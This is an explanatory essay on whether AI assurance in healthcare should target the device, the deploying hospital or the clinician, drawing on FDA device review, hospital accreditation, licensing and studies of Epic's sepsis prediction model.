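# Should AI Assurance Target the Model, the Deploying Institution or the Individual User? Lessons from Medicine

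## The three places where medicine checks safety

AI assurance is evidence, judged by someone other than the party relying on it, that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process, documentation, product or organisation. The list does not include people. Medicine checks people too, and has done so for longer than it has checked machines, so it is a useful comparison when deciding where to check AI.

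The target of assurance is the thing or party that must pass the check. An invented example, used throughout, illustrates the possible targets. A hospital buys software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also appear in much milder illnesses. The software calculates a risk score from each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts the ward nurse when the score passes a set level. The nurse looks at the patient and decides whether to call a doctor, who decides whether to order blood tests and antibiotics or to wait.

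The model is the trained AI component, here the part that turns readings into a score. The device is the finished product with a medical purpose that falls under medical device law. It includes the model, the alert message, the score that triggers the alert and the instructions for use. The developer is the organization that builds the model or the device. Some developers build their products on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that many companies share. The hospital is the deploying institution because it uses the system in its own work and chooses the wards and the people who receive the alerts. The users are the people who act on the output, here the nurse and the doctor. With other systems, the user may be a patient.

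Medicine's nearest equivalent to a check on the model is a check on the device that contains it. There is no separate check for the model alone, although people often say "the model" when they mean the device.

### Devices, hospitals and clinicians

| | Device authorization | Hospital accreditation | Clinician's licence | Hospital privileges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The manufacturer | The hospital | The doctor or nurse | The doctor, and some senior nurses |
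| Who judges | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A private accreditor that Medicare recognizes | A state board | The hospital's governing body, on the advice of its medical staff |
| Evidence | Comparison with a device already on sale or, for the riskiest devices, clinical studies | Observation, interviews and documents | Degree, examinations, supervised training | Licence, training, references, record of past work |
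| How long it lasts | No fixed end, but a significant change can require a new submission | About three years | One to three years in most states | Usually two or three years |
| Sanction | Warning letter, recall, seizure, prosecution | Loss of accreditation, which puts Medicare payment at risk | Reprimand, probation, suspension, revocation | Restriction or loss of privileges at that hospital |

Device authorization is a regulator's permission to market a device for a stated use. In the United States, the FDA oversees more than 190,000 distinct devices, according to *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023). The agency classifies them by risk. An elastic bandage is in class I, a stethoscope in class II and a silicone breast implant in class III. Most class I devices need no review before sale. For the rest, the review depends heavily on the intended use, meaning the purpose, patients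 and setting for which the FDA authorizes the device.

Most manufacturers that need a review take the 510(k) route. They must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. It must have the same intended use, and its technology must either be the same or raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Most of these submissions need no clinical data. In 2017 the FDA cleared 3,173 devices this way, 82% of all the devices it cleared or approved. A device with low or moderate risk and no existing equivalent can take the De Novo route, and if it succeeds, later devices can use it as their comparison. Class III devices generally need premarket approval. Sarata explains that the FDA then reviews clinical and laboratory studies, inspects the factory, and judges directly whether the device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use. People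 loosely call all of these routes "approval".

A clearance has no expiry date. Manufacturers renew their registration every autumn, but this involves no new review of the device. A clearance can also be sold, unlike a doctor's licence. Under the FDA's draft guidance *Transfer of a Premarket Notification (510(k)) Clearance* (2025), a company that buys the clearance of an essentially unchanged device need not submit a new 510(k).

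When a device fails, the FDA can send warning letters, seize goods, seek injunctions and, with the Justice Department, prosecute. Manufacturers carry out nearly all recalls voluntarily after negotiating with the agency. The FDA can also revoke a premarket approval (PMA), for example when the manufacturer has not met a condition of the approval. *Withdrawal of approval of a PMA*, a rule in the online code of federal regulations (eCFR), requires the agency to offer the company a hearing first.

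Software can also be a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) put the number of authorized AI-enabled devices at about 1,450 in June 2026, most of them cleared through the 510(k) route. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) found 1,614 on the FDA's list by September, none of which used generative AI. FDA staff review a device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely the same, which suits a hip implant better than constantly revised software. Since 2022, the law has therefore let the FDA authorize future changes in advance, along with the device, through a predetermined change control plan that lists the changes and the methods for testing them.

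Accreditation is an outside body's finding that an institution meets standards for how it works. For American hospitals, that body is often the Joint Commission, a private non-profit organization. To receive payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, a hospital must meet the government's conditions of participation. It can show that it does through a state agency inspection or through accreditation, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, accepts as proof. The Joint Commission's *Federal Deemed Status Fact Sheet* calls this "deemed status" and adds that many states accept the same survey in place of their own routine licensing inspection. The Joint Commission needs CMS's approval for this role, and that approval expires. CMS renewed it until July 2030 in a 2025 notice, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs;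 Application From The Joint Commission*.

The Joint Commission surveys hospitals unannounced, at most 36 months apart. Surveyors watch staff give care, interview staff and patients in private, and read documents. Their main method is the tracer, in which they follow one patient's care through the hospital and check each step against the standards. The 2026 edition of the commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide* is 629 pages long and has modules for nursing, pharmacy and infection control, and a guide to inspecting the kitchen. No title in its table of contents mentions software or AI.

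A hospital must also report certain changes between surveys. The Joint Commission (2025) gives it 30 days to send written notice of a change in ownership, control, location, capacity, services or required licensure, and a hospital that doesn't may lose its accreditation. The list does not include buying a sepsis alarm. A hospital that loses accreditation can stay open and seek certification from the state agency instead. If it fails there too, its Medicare payments stop, and few hospitals could survive without them.

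Individual clinicians must pass several checks, including getting a licence, which is a state's permission to practise a profession. State medical boards require doctors to have a medical degree, pass a national series of examinations and complete at least a year of supervised training. State nursing boards run a similar process for nurses. A doctor's licence is so broad that it legally allows a dermatologist to perform surgery. Board certification is more specific. Private specialty boards certify doctors who have finished training in a field and passed its examinations. Certification is voluntary, though many employers and insurers require it.

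The hospital then makes its own decision. It checks a clinician's qualifications (credentialing) and decides which procedures they may perform there (privileging). Medicare's conditions forbid a hospital to base privileges on board certification alone, so it must also look at the doctor's record. A hospital that restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days over competence or conduct must report it to a federal register, the National Practitioner Data Bank, which other hospitals must consult before granting that doctor privileges. Ward nurses usually hold no privileges. Their hospital checks their licence and competence as any employer would, so the doctor and the nurse who use the sepsis alarm are checked in different ways.

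### Why the checks grew up apart

Terry, in *Of Regulating Healthcare AI and Robots*, traces the safety regulation of American healthcare to state medical practice acts, which are well over a century old, and later federal laws on drugs and devices. The split follows the Constitution. States hold a general "police power" to protect residents' health and safety, and they used it to decide who could practise medicine. Congress has no such general power, but it can regulate interstate commerce, which includes products that cross state lines. Lewis (2020) calls the resulting division the practice-products distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* (2026) describes how federal law developed from a 1906 ban on selling adulterated or misbranded food and drugs to the 1938 act, which made manufacturers show that new drugs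 were safe before selling them. Congress extended review before sale to certain devices in 1976.

Congress also wrote the boundary into law. Under *Practice of medicine* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code, federal food and drug law does not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition. If the FDA authorizes the sepsis alarm for adults on general wards, for example, a doctor may still consult it for a teenager in the emergency department.

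In 2020 the FDA banned electrical stimulation devices for curbing self-injury and aggression, but left such devices on sale for other purposes, such as helping people stop smoking. A federal appeals court overturned the ban the next year. As Sarata recounts, the court held that the agency could ban a device outright, but that banning only one use of a device still on sale would interfere with the practice of medicine. Congress amended the law at the end of 2022 to let the FDA ban a device for a particular use.

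Hospital accreditation began in the 1910s, when surgeons started inspecting hospitals on their own initiative. Professional bodies founded the Joint Commission in 1951, and when Congress created Medicare in 1965, it tied payment to the Commission's findings. The statute guaranteed the Commission's role. Congress revoked that guarantee in 2008, as CMS later noted, and required the Commission to apply for recognition like other accreditors.

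The federal government regulates medical products through its power over commerce and hospitals through the conditions it attaches to payment, while states regulate clinicians through licences. In practice these roles overlap, since state courts hear claims over defective products and Medicare's conditions govern how a hospital supervises its doctors. AI makes the division less clear, because a sepsis alarm is sold as a product but provides the kind of judgement about a patient that a clinician would otherwise make. Some people have therefore proposed licensing AI as if it were a clinician.

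### What each regime would ask about the sepsis alarm

The alarm might escape the FDA altogether. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and one of the criteria, as the Congressional Research Service explains, is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that displays a bare score would have trouble meeting it. In the invented example the alarm counts as a device and goes through the 510(k) route, so FDA reviewers would put questions like these to the developer:

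- Which patients is it for, on which wards, and should the message prompt a closer look or start treatment?
- Which device already on sale is it equivalent to, and do the differences raise new questions of safety?
- In testing, how many cases of sepsis did it miss, and how many of its alarms were false?
- Which future changes to the model will need a new submission?

Surveyors would have to work from general standards, since the Joint Commission wrote most of them with other things in mind. Applied to the alarm, they come to something like this:

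- Who in the hospital decided to use it, and who is responsible for it now?
- Did the hospital try it on its own patients before relying on it? (This is local validation.)
- Does the nurse on a night shift know what to do when the message arrives?
- Would anyone notice drift, a change in performance because the patients, the data or the surroundings have changed?

Of the doctor and the nurse, a state board or a hospital's credentialing committee would mostly ask what it asks already:

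- Does this person hold a current licence, with no discipline that bears on the work?
- Do the doctor's training and record show competence in recognizing and treating sepsis?

Neither question concerns the alarm, so a user check designed for AI would also have to test, at a minimum, whether the person can tell when the alarm is wrong. Users of such systems are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

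### The question in dispute

All three checks apply to an ordinary infusion pump. The FDA clears the pump, surveyors look at how the hospital maintains it, and a licensed nurse sets the dose. A few medical regimes combine the checks in a single scheme. Hardly anyone in the debate over AI wants only one of the three, so the disagreement is about which should carry the main burden of proof and which may rely on the others.

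A target carries the main burden if it must pass its check before anyone may use the system, and if the people running the other checks may rely on that result. If the burden falls on the device, the developer must prove that the sepsis alarm works, and the hospital may install it on the strength of the FDA's decision. If it falls on the hospital, the hospital must also show that the FDA-cleared alarm works on its own patients before switching it on. If it falls on the user, the developer may sell the alarm after a light review, but only clinicians who have shown that they can catch its mistakes may act on it.

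Medicine already has formal arrangements for relying on someone else's check. CMS relies on the Joint Commission's accreditation of hospitals, and a 510(k) reviewer relies in part on an earlier decision about an older device. This avoids repeating work, but any error in the original check passes to everyone who relied on it. CMS guards against that by sending inspectors to a random sample of the accredited hospitals.

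## The case for checking the model or device

The argument for putting the main burden of proof on the device has four premises:

1. The hazard lies in the artifact. Patients come to harm mainly because a product gives wrong answers, so the product is what needs testing.
2. A central reviewer can test what thousands of buyers cannot.
3. The developer can bound the intended use tightly enough for a test to cover it.
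4. The product that hospitals use is the one that the reviewer assessed.

Software that screens for diabetic eye disease fits all four well. Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices any loss of sight, so people with diabetes need regular checks. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) names LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system, meaning that no doctor has to interpret the images. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph both retinas, and the software reports whether it found signs of disease. Patients with signs of disease should see an eye specialist, and the rest should return in a year. Before the FDA authorized the system in 2018, its developer ran a prospective trial, enrolling patients first and collecting their results afterwards. Clinic staff used the software on people with diabetes, and expert graders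 separately judged the same patients' eyes for comparison. The task was narrow, and the trial took place in the kind of clinic that would later buy the product.

Many AI devices reach the market with much less evidence than that.

### What each route asks of AI software

By The Medical Futurist's count, the FDA's AI list had 1,614 devices in September 2026, of which 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the devices. The true total is probably higher, because the agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries. The FDA warns in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, its introduction to the list, that the list is not comprehensive.

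For a 510(k), the developer states the new device's intended use, chooses an older device, known as the predicate, and compares the two point by point. It must submit evidence that the differences do not make the new device less safe or less effective.

The evidence can be quite thin. UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin according to a plan set by their clinician. Its developer chose the d-Nav System, another insulin-dosing program, as the predicate. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, the two have the same intended use, users and settings, and differ mainly in which insulins they support. The summary's entry under "Clinical Studies" is "Not applicable". The developer submitted usability studies with patients and clinicians, as well as software specifications, test results, a risk analysis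 and documentation of cybersecurity measures. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency received the application on September 29, 2025 and cleared it on December 23. The FDA classified the app under its regulation for lung-function calculators, which also covers software that calculates drug doses.

Other developers go further. Some test their software on stored scans or records whose correct reading they already know, which is called retrospective validation. Some run prospective trials, though the 510(k) route does not require them.

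De Novo applicants have no predicate, so they must show directly that the device's benefits outweigh its risks. If they succeed, the FDA creates a new class of device and sets the controls that later products of the same type must meet. The eye-screening software took this route because no earlier device made that diagnosis without a doctor. Premarket approval is the most demanding route, and the FDA has approved only 21 AI devices through it in about three decades.

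### Software that escapes review

Device review offers no protection against software that is not legally a device. The exemption for decision-support software comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, sets out the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or monitoring equipment.
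- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA this year loosened its guidance on how it reads these criteria. The current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29 and replaced one from three weeks earlier. Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer the clinician more than one option to avoid review. Now the FDA will use "enforcement discretion", which means choosing not to apply its requirements, for software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical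 Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that developers will decide for themselves when only one is appropriate. Producing a risk score no longer rules out an exemption either.

Urgency still affects whether software is regulated. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history and blood pressure can be exempt, but AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* notes that it becomes a device if it predicts imminent events. Cooley's examples of regulated software include anything whose recommendations need an immediate response, such as within 24 hours. The sepsis alarm clearly belongs in this category. Software for patients and caregivers is also regulated if it otherwise meets the definition of a device, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

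Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, thinks the exemption should be wider and objected to the stricter 2022 guidance. *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025) argues that the guidance could turn almost any AI tool inside an electronic medical record into a device, and that companies would leave out useful features to avoid review. Gottlieb would let tools that inform clinicians without making autonomous decisions go on sale without premarket review, and have the FDA check afterwards that they improve care. The worry about lost features is reasonable, but the exemption makes clinicians responsible for catching the software's mistakes by reviewing its reasoning, and nobody has to show that clinicians can do this.

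Other AI products reach patients by different paths. In 2024, MedTech Dive reported, Dexcom began offering a generative AI feature with the glucose sensors it sells without a prescription, and said that this kind of wellness advice needed no submission to the FDA. An FDA pilot called TEMPO exempts some digital health products from premarket authorization while their developers collect data on real patients. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent. General chatbots, which many people ask about their health, are outside the FDA's purview.

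### Where the hazard lies

For software that does count as a device, recall records give some support to the idea that the product is the main source of danger. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). There were 182 recall events, counting each pairing of a device with a recall, because some devices had several recalls and some recalls covered several devices. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost function. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, because an AI-enabled device can be a whole machine with AI in only one part.

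However, recall records will show mostly product faults, wherever most of the harm comes from, because a recall is a manufacturer's response to a problem with its product. If a hospital installs a working sepsis alarm on a ward with too few nurses to answer it, patients may die, but the manufacturer will have no faulty product to recall.

Even these records contain signs of trouble outside the product. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) followed 903 AI devices from authorization to recall. They estimated that, at any given time, devices with reports of incorrect use were recalled at about three times the rate of devices without such reports. The estimate is very uncertain, since the 95% credible interval for the ratio runs from 0.97 to 10.71, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

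Supporters of device review can reply that much misuse begins with bad design. If tired nurses keep misreading an alert, the developer could have found that out by watching nurses use it, and the FDA can ask for this kind of test. UpDoc's usability studies included patients with varying experience with technology and with managing their diabetes.

A check on the device therefore also covers part of what users do, but it cannot cover staffing or follow-up. A patient whom the eye-screening software correctly refers can still go blind if no specialist has a free appointment.

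### One reviewer or thousands of buyers

One argument for a central reviewer is that a single hospital may see too few cases to measure an error rate precisely. Suppose the sepsis alarm misses 20% of cases and a hospital tries it on 50 patients with sepsis. The hospital should expect 10 misses but could easily see 6 or 14 by chance. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the miss rate and n is the number of cases. With 50 cases, the margin is about 11 percentage points either way, so the hospital could not tell a good alarm from a poor one. A developer that pools 2,000 cases from many hospitals cuts the margin to less than 2 points.

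A regulator can also see information that buyers cannot. The FDA says its public summaries leave out most of the information that an application may contain. According to MedTech Dive, it has also suggested that companies could voluntarily file confidential information about their foundation models. Reviewers could then consult this information, which few hospitals could get from a supplier, when another company builds a device on one of the models.

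Hospitals and doctors often prefer this arrangement too. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in this outcome, since their members may have to do any testing that developers don't.

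A central reviewer could demand good evidence but often doesn't. Lee and colleagues found that 43.4% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate earlier research reported for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Lee and colleagues concluded that the 510(k) process may miss early failures.

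That finding needs some caution because the team relied on public summaries, so a device with no reported validation may still have had some. They also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, and they had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. Recall was more strongly linked to being made by a publicly traded company (odds ratio 5.9) than to missing validation. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch early, but large companies might also be better at finding and reporting faults. The health department, which oversees the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

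The newer study found a weaker link. Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the hazard of recall of devices with published studies, but the interval, from 0.84 to 3.52, is compatible with no link. Both studies drew on AI devices that the FDA had authorized by late 2024, so their samples must overlap heavily and the second doesn't independently test the first. Together, they make it plausible that better evidence before sale would prevent some recalls, but they don't show how many.

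This evidence counts against the standard that the central reviewer applies, not against having a central reviewer. Congress or the FDA could raise that standard without moving the burden to hospitals. Lee and colleagues propose prospective evaluation before clearance, or clearances that lapse unless the developer supplies confirming data. Their figures give little reason to insist on prospective validation, though the comparison covers only the 60 recalled devices. Among these, devices with retrospective validation averaged 1.9 recalls each, those with prospective validation 2.0, and those with no validation 3.4.

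### Bounding the use

Testing a device on a sample of patients works when later patients resemble the sample. The eye-screening software only receives photographs of the retinas of people with diabetes, so a few hundred of them can represent the rest. A general-purpose language model responds to whatever its users type, so it has no such population. One person asks about a rash, another pastes in a discharge letter, and a third describes chest pain halfway through a conversation about recipes. A tester can write thousands of questions and have no way of knowing whether they resemble the ones people will ask. The model can also answer the same question differently on different days.

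The FDA acknowledged this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the kind that produces new text, images or other content. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's view that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The discussion paper suggests an alternative inspired by how doctors qualify, but it is not guidance and does not change policy. Developers normally set pass marks before they test a device. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, noted in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the discussion paper does not cover how to derive them for a product whose outputs vary.

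The best reply is that the FDA would evaluate the finished device, as the developer configures it for real use, so nobody needs to test the general-purpose model. A developer can build a narrow device on a broad model. In September 2026, for example, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reported the clearance of software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The software uses a foundation model, but it takes in X-rays and returns marked locations, so the developer can test it much like any older detection program.

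It is hard to tell whether the FDA has authorized a device that uses generative AI. Some time after the August paper, the health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not, and The Medical Futurist found no such device on the September list. But according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), UpDoc announced in June that it had clearance for what the company called the first medical software with patient-facing large language models. The FDA's decision summary doesn't mention a language model, only a "Conversation Service" and voice and text input. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a regulatory consultancy, cautions that the announcement may concern a different version from the one in the public record. The FDA's list can't settle the question because the agency has only said that it will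 explore ways to tag devices that contain language models.

The disagreement matters less than it seems, because fixed rules calculate UpDoc's insulin doses within limits that a clinician sets. If a language model is involved, it probably handles the conversation and passes the patient's answers to those rules. Innolitics concludes that the main danger is a wrong fact rather than an invented dose. If a patient reports a blood sugar of 180 and the software records 118, the rules will work correctly but give the wrong instruction. A developer can test for such errors because the list of facts to extract is short.

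In late November there was still no public sign of an authorized device that writes open-ended medical text. Harrison.ai announced that month that the FDA had given its software for drafting radiology reports breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up development and review. The product is for investigational use only and the FDA has not cleared it, according to the company's release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

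So developers can limit the uses of a language model, but only by giving up much of what makes it useful. An assistant that answers any medical question cannot pass this kind of test, and labeling it for only a few topics does not stop people from asking about others. Many companies avoid the problem by building administrative tools and other products that need no review. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

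Finally, supporters of device review assume that hospitals use the product the reviewer assessed. Critics can object that developers keep revising software after they sell it. Supporters can answer that significant changes may already require a new submission, and that the FDA can authorize other changes in advance through a change control plan.

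## The case for accrediting the deploying institution

Even software that never changes can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) therefore argued in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* that regulators should assess whole systems as well as products. Their definition of a system includes the staff who enter the data, the doctors who react to the output and the insurers who decide what to pay for. They counted even the eye-screening software, which its maker sells as autonomous, as part of a larger system.

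One of their examples, from an FDA discussion paper, is close to the sepsis alarm. A developer retrains software that warns when a patient is about to deteriorate. The new version catches as many cases as the old one and raises no more false alarms, but it warns 15 minutes earlier. A nurse who answers the earlier alert may find a patient who still looks well, and after a few such visits may stop taking the alerts seriously, a problem that testing the software alone would not reveal.

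In the early 2000s, Medicare began to pay extra for the use of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. A later study found that doctors read the images no better with it, and in some ways worse. Payment rules can also change how people use software. Gerke and colleagues point out that a doctor who is free to overrule a recommendation may rarely do so if the insurer pays only for what the software recommends.

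Under the fullest version of the system view, regulators would examine each hospital's staffing and workflow before authorizing software for use there, and might authorize it only for particular trained users. Gerke and colleagues thought today's regulators could not do this, because they lack the expertise and resources and would face political obstacles, and instead proposed smaller steps such as more testing with real users, compulsory training and monitoring after sale.

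Accreditors already send people into hospitals, so they are obvious candidates for the work that the FDA can't do. The case for giving it to them depends on three claims: that an AI system's performance depends on local patients, data and workflow, that hospitals can measure that performance, and that accreditation makes them measure it.

### One alarm in many hospitals

The best evidence for the first claim comes from a real sepsis alarm. Epic Systems sells the electronic health record that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that runs inside the record and gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

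Researchers usually evaluate such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A team at the University of Michigan checked the model against the records of 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The team ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened, because a warning is no use by then. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the AUROC as 0.63, against the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert level the team examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged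 patients had sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model caught only 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap largely to how Epic had built the model rather than to differences between Michigan's patients and Epic's. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. It even used antibiotic orders as an input. A competent central reviewer could have caught these problems, so the Michigan study is a better argument for independent testing than for testing in every hospital.

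A later study isolates the local effect better. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a test of the model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, possibly because sepsis is harder to pick out in people who are already very sick. The researchers suggested that the model might be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill, though those hospitals may also have less sepsis to find.

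In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which health systems can tune on their own past patients before they switch it on. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all tuned it this way. To compare the health systems fairly, they found the alert threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

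| Wong and colleagues' results | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases too early for a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the sites still differed, and the third row of the table matters most to a hospital about to switch the alarm on. No single alert level would have suited both Michigan and Emory. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's level of 37. With Michigan's level of 14, Emory would have caught more cases but had more false alarms.

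The last row partly reflects workflow. In a patient's first hour, the model needs a blood count to give a reliable score, and hospitals differ in how quickly they draw blood and get a result. Nurses would also need a way to handle the alerts, since at each site between 21 and 35 scores crossed the alert level for every one that did so in the 12 hours before sepsis. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts but would not make them more accurate.

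Wong and colleagues may have overestimated the model's accuracy. The alarms were live, so an alert could have prompted a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that were part of the study's definition of sepsis. The team found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. They did not measure whether the alarm saved lives.

Epic itself accepts that local conditions matter and expects hospitals to do some of the testing. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that researchers at Northwell Health pooled 22 outside studies of the company's prediction tools and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for sepsis. An Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, and that the company already advises its customers to validate and customize the tools locally.

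### Whether hospitals can measure it

Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, showed how a hospital can do this well. Before deciding whether to use the second version of Epic's model, it trained the model on about 250,000 of its own past encounters. It then ran the model for more than five months, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. The alarm therefore could not influence treatment, which avoided the problem Wong and colleagues faced.

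In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored a prediction model against three standard definitions of sepsis in 198,494 encounters. The AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under the one most researchers use, and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance.

The choice of patients mattered even more. Under the research definition, the AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, and many were probably easy to tell apart from the ones who did. A hospital could therefore get a flattering result without misreporting anything, just by including them. To get comparable figures, an accreditor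 would have to specify both the definition and the group of patients.

The shortage of cases that favours a central reviewer also affects small hospitals. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. During the whole test, the two had 102 sepsis cases in total under the research definition and only 19 under the Medicare-based one. If the alarm catches 60% of cases, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with 102 cases and about 22 with 19. Each hospital had only a share of those cases, so neither could have learned much on its own in that time.

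Most hospitals say they test their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analyzed a national survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI within their health records in 2024. Of these, 82% had checked at least a few of their models for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 74% had checked for bias, such as a higher false alarm rate for one group of patients. Fewer had tested most or all of their models, with 71% doing so for accuracy and 57% for bias, up from 63% and 44% a year earlier. After installation, 58% had monitored most or all of their models.

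Within these averages, hospitals that belong to a larger system tested their models far more than independent hospitals did. In 2024, 76% of system members had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. For bias, the figures were 62% and 31%. The accuracy figure was also lower for rural hospitals (60%) than for urban ones (75%), and lower for government-owned hospitals (53%) than for for-profit ones (83%). It was 80% among customers of the leading health record vendor and 52% among other hospitals, perhaps because the vendor helps with the testing.

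Fewer independent hospitals use predictive AI, which limits the harm. Only 37% had any, compared with 86% of system members. Multiplying the rates gives a rough estimate that a fifth of all hospitals in each group use predictive AI without reporting accuracy tests on most of it. But a system member probably has staff elsewhere in the system who could run the tests, while an independent hospital may have nobody.

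The survey probably overstates how well hospitals test predictive AI. Hospitals reported on themselves, usually through their chief information officer, and an "evaluation" could be anything from a study like the one at Mass General Brigham to a brief, informal check. Hospitals could also count tests on data from their wider health system, so one may have answered yes because of results from another hospital in its system. But the nine-hospital study found that Epic's model performed differently even within one network. Another 15% of the hospitals using predictive AI did not know whether anyone had checked its accuracy.

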